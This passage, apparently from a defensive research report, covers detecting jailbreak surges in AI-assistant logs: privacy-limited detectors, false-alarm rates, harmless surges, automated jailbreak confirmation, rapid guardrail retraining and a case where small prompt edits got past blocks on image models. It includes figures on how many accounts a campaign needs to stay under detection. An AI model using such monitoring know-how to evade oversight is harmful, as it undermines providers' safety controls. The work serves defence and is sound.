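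Those protections also reduced the number of published clusters by 41%, from 54 to 32, but the missing clusters contained only about 7% of the planted details. If the details were spread fairly evenly, those clusters held a similarly small share of the conversations. Losing them would hardly affect a study of popular topics, but they might include the clusters needed to find a small campaign.

Differential privacy sets a firmer limit. If a detector protects each account with a total privacy budget of ε, and δ is zero, a group of k accounts can make any result, including an alarm, at most e^(kε) times as likely. With ε = 0.04 and 29 accounts, that factor is about 3.2. If the detector has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each day, a campaign using those 29 accounts can raise the daily chance of an alarm to at most 0.32%, however many requests it sends.

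For an even chance of detection, the campaign would need at least 156 accounts. With a privacy budget of 0.1 it would need at least 63, and with a budget of 1, at least 7. A real detector would probably need more. A better algorithm can't avoid this limit, because the privacy guarantee requires hiding the effect of a few accounts. A viral jailbreak with 5,800 users is far above the limit.

### The case for formal guarantees

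The strongest reason to accept these losses is that informal filters can fail in ways their designers didn't expect. Clio's protections depend on how particular models respond to particular instructions, and Liu and colleagues point out that future models may respond differently. A mathematical guarantee holds even when a model does a poor job of removing private details.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an outsider could extract private medical facts from a local copy of Clio, using artificial patient conversations. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and told the researchers it was exploring better filters and tighter access. It also commissioned a team at Imperial College London to conduct a privacy audit of the data from its 2026 pilot.

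The auditors couldn't identify any users in two weeks, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic didn't consider this a privacy violation because many unrelated people use the project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially, which would make the research view safer for users but even less useful for finding small campaigns.

Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit should have assumed a more capable attacker, especially now that Anthropic publishes some clusters and plans to work with more outside researchers. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort, partly because an outsider wouldn't know when a study was collecting data.

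In *Research highlight*, the privacy consultant Damien Desfontaines argues that companies should at least explain why they don't need provable protection. He notes that Urania resisted the attack much better than Clio, even with a privacy budget of 25. At that setting, the formal guarantee is almost meaningless, because one conversation could make a result 72 billion times as likely. Urania's protection in the test must have come from how the system worked in practice, including the noise and the limited keywords.

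Desfontaines also accepts that Clio may not need differential privacy, partly because Anthropic didn't seem to be sharing the data publicly. Anthropic has since made the clusters from the pilot public, but not the results of the safety runs. Those results are supposed to identify accounts, so a guarantee that hid them would defeat the purpose.

A provider could therefore publish heavily protected statistics and let a small team run burst detectors on full counts. Users would then depend on the provider's controls over its own staff. Anthropic's threat model for the pilot, which the auditors used, covers only data shared with outside researchers, not the company's internal use of Clio.

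## Can false alarms be sorted out quickly enough to act?

A safety team that runs burst detectors on full counts still has to check the alarms. If the team watches many phrases at once, most alarms will come from chance, and many of the others from harmless events such as exams and football matches. Stricter thresholds and automatic checks can reduce the alarms to a number that a few people could handle. Acting in time is harder, because in a production system with published timings, a fix takes at least 16 hours, and a short surge could be over by then.

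### How many alarms come from chance

Suppose the team tests 100,000 phrases every hour, or 2.4 million tests a day. Each phrase normally appears 4.17 times an hour on the imagined assistant, and the alarm goes off at 11 uses, three standard deviations above the baseline. The bell curve gives a false alarm probability of 0.00135 per test, or about 3,200 false alarms a day. The exact Poisson probability is 0.00384, or about 9,200 a day. Checking 9,200 alarms at five minutes each would take 96 people working eight-hour shifts.

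A stricter threshold reduces the load quickly but misses more small bursts. The last column shows the chance of missing an hour in which ten extra people use a phrase.

| Standard deviations above baseline | Uses that trigger an alarm | False alarms a day | Chance of missing 10 extra uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 9,200 | 2% |
| 4 | 13 | 960 | 21% |
| 5 | 15 | 76 | 60% |
| 6 | 17 | 5 | 87% |
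| 7 | 19 | 0.2 | 97% |

An hour with 20 extra uses would trigger the alarm at every setting. The team could also keep the threshold at 11 but wait for two hours in a row that trigger it. That leaves about 35 false alarms a day and catches 97% of bursts that add ten uses in both hours, though it misses bursts that last only one hour.

A further option is to let the threshold depend on how many phrases are rising. The statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard method in 1995. The team chooses q, the share of alarms it can accept as false, say 10%. For each of the m phrases it calculates p, the probability that chance alone would produce a count at least as high, and ranks the phrases from the smallest p to the largest. It then finds the last position k in the ranking where

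p ≤ q · k / m

and raises an alarm for every phrase down to that point. With 100,000 phrases, one that rises alone needs 18 uses in an hour. If 50 rise together, 15 uses each are enough. This suits long jailbreak templates, which make dozens of phrases rise at once.

All of these figures rely on the Poisson formula, and real counts vary more than it predicts. If the variance were three times as large and the counts followed the negative binomial distribution (a common model for such data), even an alarm set at 20 uses would go off by chance about 6,300 times a day. The Poisson formula predicts one such false alarm every three weeks. The team should therefore measure its false alarm rate on old logs instead of calculating it.

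Counting accounts removes the extra variation caused by scripts that repeat a prompt. But a minimum of 20 accounts an hour would delay detection of slow spread. In the earlier example, use of a template grew from 20 to 400 a day over 23 days, and a daily test with a fixed baseline raised an alarm at 34 uses a day. The hourly minimum would probably not be met until about 300 uses a day, more than two weeks later.

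### Real surges with harmless causes

A statistical threshold can't remove a surge that really happened. If a homework assignment sends thousands of students to the same assistant, the burst is real and would count as a correct discovery under the Benjamini–Hochberg method.

Product launches cause some of the largest surges. When Google released its Nano Banana image model in 2025, 10 million people started using the Gemini app within a week and users made more than 200 million images, according to Tucker-Ray and colleagues. Almost any feature related to images would have burst. A detector that treated new accounts as suspicious would have raised especially many false alarms that week.

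Viral image styles are harder to tell from jailbreaks because some have the same structure. Tucker-Ray and colleagues tried a prompt, based on a social media post, that asked for a miniature model of a basketball arena with the score of a recent game. Anyone could copy the long description and change the game, just as people copy a jailbreak template and change the payload. In the viral clusters, users were about twice as likely to start again with nearly the same prompt as to ask for a small change, so a count of prompts would overstate the number of people.

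School terms produce surges that a provider can partly predict. *Chatbot Conversations in Physics Education* (2026) describes a university course whose students sent its chatbot 1,642 requests in one term, or roughly 16 a day. They sent 92 on the day of the first exam and 38 on the day of the final. A provider could have predicted the dates of both peaks from a calendar, but would have overestimated the size of the last if it had relied on the first.

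News and elections can increase conversations about a whole subject at once. Tamkin and colleagues report that when Anthropic clustered conversations about US politics before the 2024 elections, some clusters were plainly harmless, such as requests to explain the political system. The topic alone would not have separated these from the election-related activity that Anthropic removed, most of which was general campaigning that its rules forbid, such as writing campaign material.

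Suspicious wording doesn't prove that a burst is misuse either. Three of the ten most common templates that Hicke and Tomlinson found in WildChat-4.8M tell the model to disregard its earlier instructions, as many jailbreaks do, but one asks for articles about films and the other two process job advertisements. Together, the three account for almost 73,000 conversations. Safety flags can also mislead. Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged ordinary programming questions about security and combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons, so a popular new game could look like a wave of violent requests.

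The team can keep a list of templates it has already judged harmless and ignore later surges in their use. The list would save a lot of work, since 774 templates make up 39% of WildChat-4.8M. But a small edit can turn a harmless template into a harmful one, so the team would still need to watch the model's replies.

### Confirming that a template is a jailbreak

The team can check a bursting template automatically with active monitoring, the system Piet and colleagues built to find new jailbreaks. The system combines the template with ten different harmful requests and scores it by the number of types of harm in the replies. A template must score at least 5 to count as a universal jailbreak.

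Counting types of harm instead of harmful replies prevents the common mistake of giving a high score to a prompt that produces only one type of harm. For example, if ten different requests are each added to the end of a long violent story, the model may ignore them and give a violent reply every time. All ten replies are then harmful, but they contain the same type of harm, so the score is 1. If the model refuses all ten requests, the score is 0. A strong universal jailbreak can score close to 10.

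The check missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful replies and 18.5% of all jailbreak attempts. The second figure is higher mostly because the check never examines a prompt if the original reply was harmless. This limit matters much less for a burst, because it contains many copies of the prompt. If classifiers flag 31% of the replies, as they did for one kind of role-play on Claude, the chance that they flag none of the first ten is about 2%.

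Burst detection would also reduce the number of false alarms caused by the check's 1% false positive rate. If the team ran the check on all 10 million daily conversations, it would wrongly identify up to 100,000 prompts as jailbreaks. If the team checked only 100 bursting templates a day, two of which were jailbreaks, it would expect to catch both and wrongly flag about one harmless template, using 1,000 test requests. The false positive rate could be higher for bursting templates, since Piet and colleagues measured it on ordinary prompts, and harmless prompts that burst may look more like jailbreaks.

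Some of the mistakes occurred because the tests used Mistral-7B, a small model with weak safeguards. Mistral sometimes answered a harmful request that contained no jailbreak, then answered the test requests too. Some templates were so long that the model had little room left to reply. A provider could avoid much of this by testing on its own assistant, where a template that defeats only weaker models would correctly fail.

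The check is most useful for techniques that nobody has seen before. Piet and colleagues tried it on prompts from GCG and AutoDAN, two methods that generate jailbreaks by automated search. Among prompts that produced harmful replies, it caught 79% of those from GCG and 51% of those from AutoDAN, compared with 14% and 10% for the team's regularly retrained classifier. Most of its misses came from the separation step, which handled templates containing nonsense text poorly.

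A person should still look at the result before the provider changes anything. At Sangfor, the Chinese company whose guardrail screens live traffic, staff spend about two hours confirming each new threat and preparing examples. Ming and colleagues write that they keep this step because it makes the system hard to poison. Without it, somebody could flood the service with harmless prompts that looked like an attack and train the guardrail to block ordinary users.

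### Blocking prompts and banning accounts

Once the team has confirmed a jailbreak, it can block the template, act against the accounts that used it, or do both. Banning an account needs better evidence than blocking a template, because a user banned by mistake loses their account, while one blocked by mistake only has a request refused.

Anthropic doesn't automatically ban accounts that appear in a suspicious cluster. Tamkin and colleagues explain that a cluster may include people who have broken no rules. The model that summarises a conversation can misread slang or sarcasm, the clustering can put an unusual conversation in the wrong group, and a cluster's label may not fit every conversation in it. In Anthropic's manual check, 3% of conversations didn't belong in their cluster. If the same were true of accounts, automatically banning a cluster of 1,000 would remove about 30 people by mistake.

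A viral jailbreak makes automatic bans even harder to justify, because many of the people who paste it are probably just curious. Staff can use the cluster to decide which accounts to examine, then look for repeated misuse or signs that one operator controls several of them. This review takes longer than blocking the template, but staff can block the template before the review is finished.

### How quickly defences can adapt

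Some defences update themselves without any alarm. Piet and colleagues trained a classifier, based on a small Llama model, on one month of prompts labelled by people. Every week the classifier labelled the new prompts, and they retrained it on those labels. It caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 95.8% for a version they never retrained. Retraining on human labels gave the same 99.7%. On the imagined assistant, a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% would still wrongly block about 10,000 conversations a day.

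Retraining the classifier on its own labels only works if it starts out accurate. With one week of human labels instead of a month, it couldn't reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, weekly retraining caught 97.3% of jailbreaks and monthly retraining caught 95.6%, about the same as no retraining. The jailbreaks also dated from 2023 and changed slowly. If a completely new technique appeared, the classifier would label it harmless and then be retrained on that wrong label, though confirmed bursts could be used to correct it.

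*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a defence can learn from a few examples of a new attack. For each of six jailbreak techniques, the researchers gave a language model a successful example and had it write up to 1,000 similar prompts with other harmful requests. They then used these prompts to train a guard model that screens what users write.

After one example of each technique, the guard reduced successful attacks of the same kind by 99.6% and those using unfamiliar variants by 93.6%. Across both kinds of attack, the success rate averaged 12% without the extra prompts and about 1.3% with them. Refusals of harmless WildChat prompts rose only slightly, probably in part because the guard had trained on other WildChat prompts.

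If one example is enough to act on, waiting for 20 accounts to use a jailbreak wastes time. But somebody has to find that example first, and Peng and colleagues assume that the provider can recognise a harmful reply after sending it. A burst could help the team decide which of many flagged replies to deal with first.

The models in that study, GPT-4o and two small open models, are now old. More recently, Ming and colleagues at Sangfor used a similar approach on live traffic from April to June 2026. Their system writes about 4,000 training examples for each new threat, checks them, and retrains a small guardrail model. A typical update takes 16 hours: two for staff to confirm the threat, five to write the examples, three to check them, and six to train the model. Harder cases take 24 hours. The same work took 40 to 90 hours by hand.

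The system dealt with 14 of the 15 new threats in that period. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, so staff took over. On the six threats the paper covers in detail, the updated guardrail had F1 scores of 96% to 99%. Missed attacks and false alarms both lower F1. The guardrail also scored 92% to 97% on reproductions of three published attacks it had not been trained on.

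The 16 hours don't include the time before anyone noticed the threat, a delay that burst detection might shorten. Ming and colleagues don't say how long the attacks had been in use by that point.

A defence can also adapt by storing examples instead of retraining. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks prompts and replies. When the prompt check misses a jailbreak but the reply check catches it, the system adds the prompt to a library and compares later prompts with it. The library started empty, and detection rose from 3.3% to 80% after an average of 90 attacks. If 200 people an hour were pasting a jailbreak, 90 attacks would take less than half an hour. The researchers deliberately chose old, weakly protected models as targets, so the system might have fewer successful attacks to learn from on current assistants.

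*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guardrail that learned some template-based attacks in only two updates. A serious limitation is that it adapts only when a prompt looks unusual. When Ming and colleagues tested it on their six threats, it never reacted to two kinds of misinformation because the requests looked like ordinary traffic. A rise in the number of these requests might still have revealed the two threats.

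### What an early warning can prevent

The value of speed depends on how long people keep using the jailbreak. Suppose people paste a jailbreak template 200 times an hour for six hours. Even if the alarm goes off immediately, a fix that takes 16 hours prevents none of those 1,200 uses.

Suppose the template that grows from 20 to 400 uses a day over 23 days then stays at 400 until day 208, the average lifetime of the larger jailbreak families that Shen and colleagues found in 2023. People would use it about 77,000 times. If an alarm on day 5 led to a working fix on day 6, fewer than 200 of those uses would come before the fix. Burst detectors are best at finding sudden surges, but early detection prevents much more misuse when a jailbreak spreads slowly and lasts for months.

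For a sudden surge, the provider could first block the exact wording, then train a broader defence. Peng and colleagues found that, after one example, automatically written text-matching rules cut successful attacks of the same kind more than 15-fold but did much worse on variants. A temporary block like this might stop most people who paste a template unchanged, and it could be ready long before a retrained guardrail.

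A fast response helps least when a single successful jailbreak can cause serious harm. Peng and colleagues say that rapid response alone may not be enough in such cases, because the provider learns about the jailbreak only after somebody has used it. They think this approach is better suited to misuse that needs many exchanges with the model, or to jailbreaks that people try on minor requests before dangerous ones.

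### When a fix doesn't last

An early warning may achieve little if the fix is weak, as a case from 2026 shows. Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse* describes a viral prompt that people were using in early May to make uncanny images with ChatGPT. Mindgard, a British security company, found that changing a word or two could make the images seriously objectionable. The results included graphic violence and sexualised images, according to a June BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline.

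Mindgard reported the prompt to OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply. Its researchers believe that OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they easily got around this. OpenAI added more safeguards after the BBC contacted it, but further small changes to the prompt still worked. Faster detection would hardly have helped, because OpenAI already had Mindgard's report.

A burst detector could also have misjudged this case. It might well have found the original prompt, and a reviewer would have marked it as a harmless joke. Changing one word of a 100-word prompt leaves it 94% similar by the measure that MinHash uses, so the harmful version would have had almost the same fingerprint. To tell them apart, the team would have needed to compare the images from each version. There are no public figures for how many people used the altered prompt, so the case shows that a fix can fail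 but not that the harmful version went viral.

It also shows why laboratory results may overstate how long a fix will last. Peng and colleagues prepared their variants in advance, so nobody changed an attack after seeing what the new guard blocked, whereas Mindgard's researchers could keep editing their attacks until one worked.

It can also be hard to confirm that a fix has worked. In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that a jailbreak still worked on Grok for Mindgard's researchers, but Grok refused every time Axios tried it. Mindgard said that repeated attempts could eventually succeed. If a jailbreak works 5% of the time, ten attempts will all fail 60% of the time, and a tester needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work. A provider can learn more from its log, which may already contain hundreds of attempts and replies.

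### A fair test of burst detection

Researchers could test burst detectors on public conversations by adding artificial surges and checking how soon each detector finds them. WildChat-4.8M is a reasonable choice because its conversations have timestamps. A fair test could work like this:

1. Use the early months to choose baselines and thresholds, then replay the later months in order. At each hour, the detector should have only the data that a live system would have had. Methods that normally use the whole series, such as Kleinberg's model and MABED, would have to run again every hour.

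2. Insert surges at random times. Some should contain 10 copies and others 300, and they should last anywhere from an hour to several weeks. In some surges everyone should paste the same text, while in others a model should reword each copy. The number of accounts and the range of harmful requests should vary too.

3. Generate a reply to each inserted prompt, so that the test covers safety flags and active monitoring as well as wording. Old jailbreaks that current assistants refuse would be safer to use than new ones, with replies from an older model.

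4. Measure the delay from the first copy to the first alarm, both in hours and in the number of copies that people had already used. Count a surge as missed if it ends without an alarm. Measure false alarms per day on the original log.

5. Compare detectors at the same number of false alarms, such as ten a day. Otherwise, a detector could appear faster simply because it goes off more often.

The inserted surges shouldn't copy their timing from JailbreaksOverTime, whose simulated jailbreaks start at their peak. The test should also include the period after September 2024, when harmless templates caused huge spikes in WildChat, because a detector that performs well only in quieter months would be of little use to a provider. Hicke and Tomlinson found that removing conversations with repeated openings cut those spikes by more than half but still left far more traffic than usual.

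Someone would have to read the alarms from the original log, because WildChat contains real jailbreaks and some of those alarms would be correct. Reviewers should record chance alarms separately from harmless surges, since a higher threshold can fix only the chance alarms. The test would also need many inserted surges, because a detector that missed 5 out of 100 could plausibly have a true miss rate anywhere from 2% to 11%.

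The largest obstacle is scale. After Hicke and Tomlinson removed addresses that many people probably shared, they had 2.5 million conversations from more than two years. The imagined assistant handles that many in about six hours. Twenty copies of a template in an hour would make up about one in seven of that hour's conversations on WildChat, but only one in 21,000 on the assistant. The test would be fairly realistic for long phrases and fingerprints, whose baseline is near zero on both services, but far too easy for topic clusters and safety flags.

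A provider could solve this by running the same test on a copy of its own logs with the prompts inserted. It could publish the delays, misses and false alarms without releasing any conversations. It might reasonably keep the thresholds secret, as Anthropic does with its number of clusters, so that an operator couldn't plan a campaign to stay just below them.
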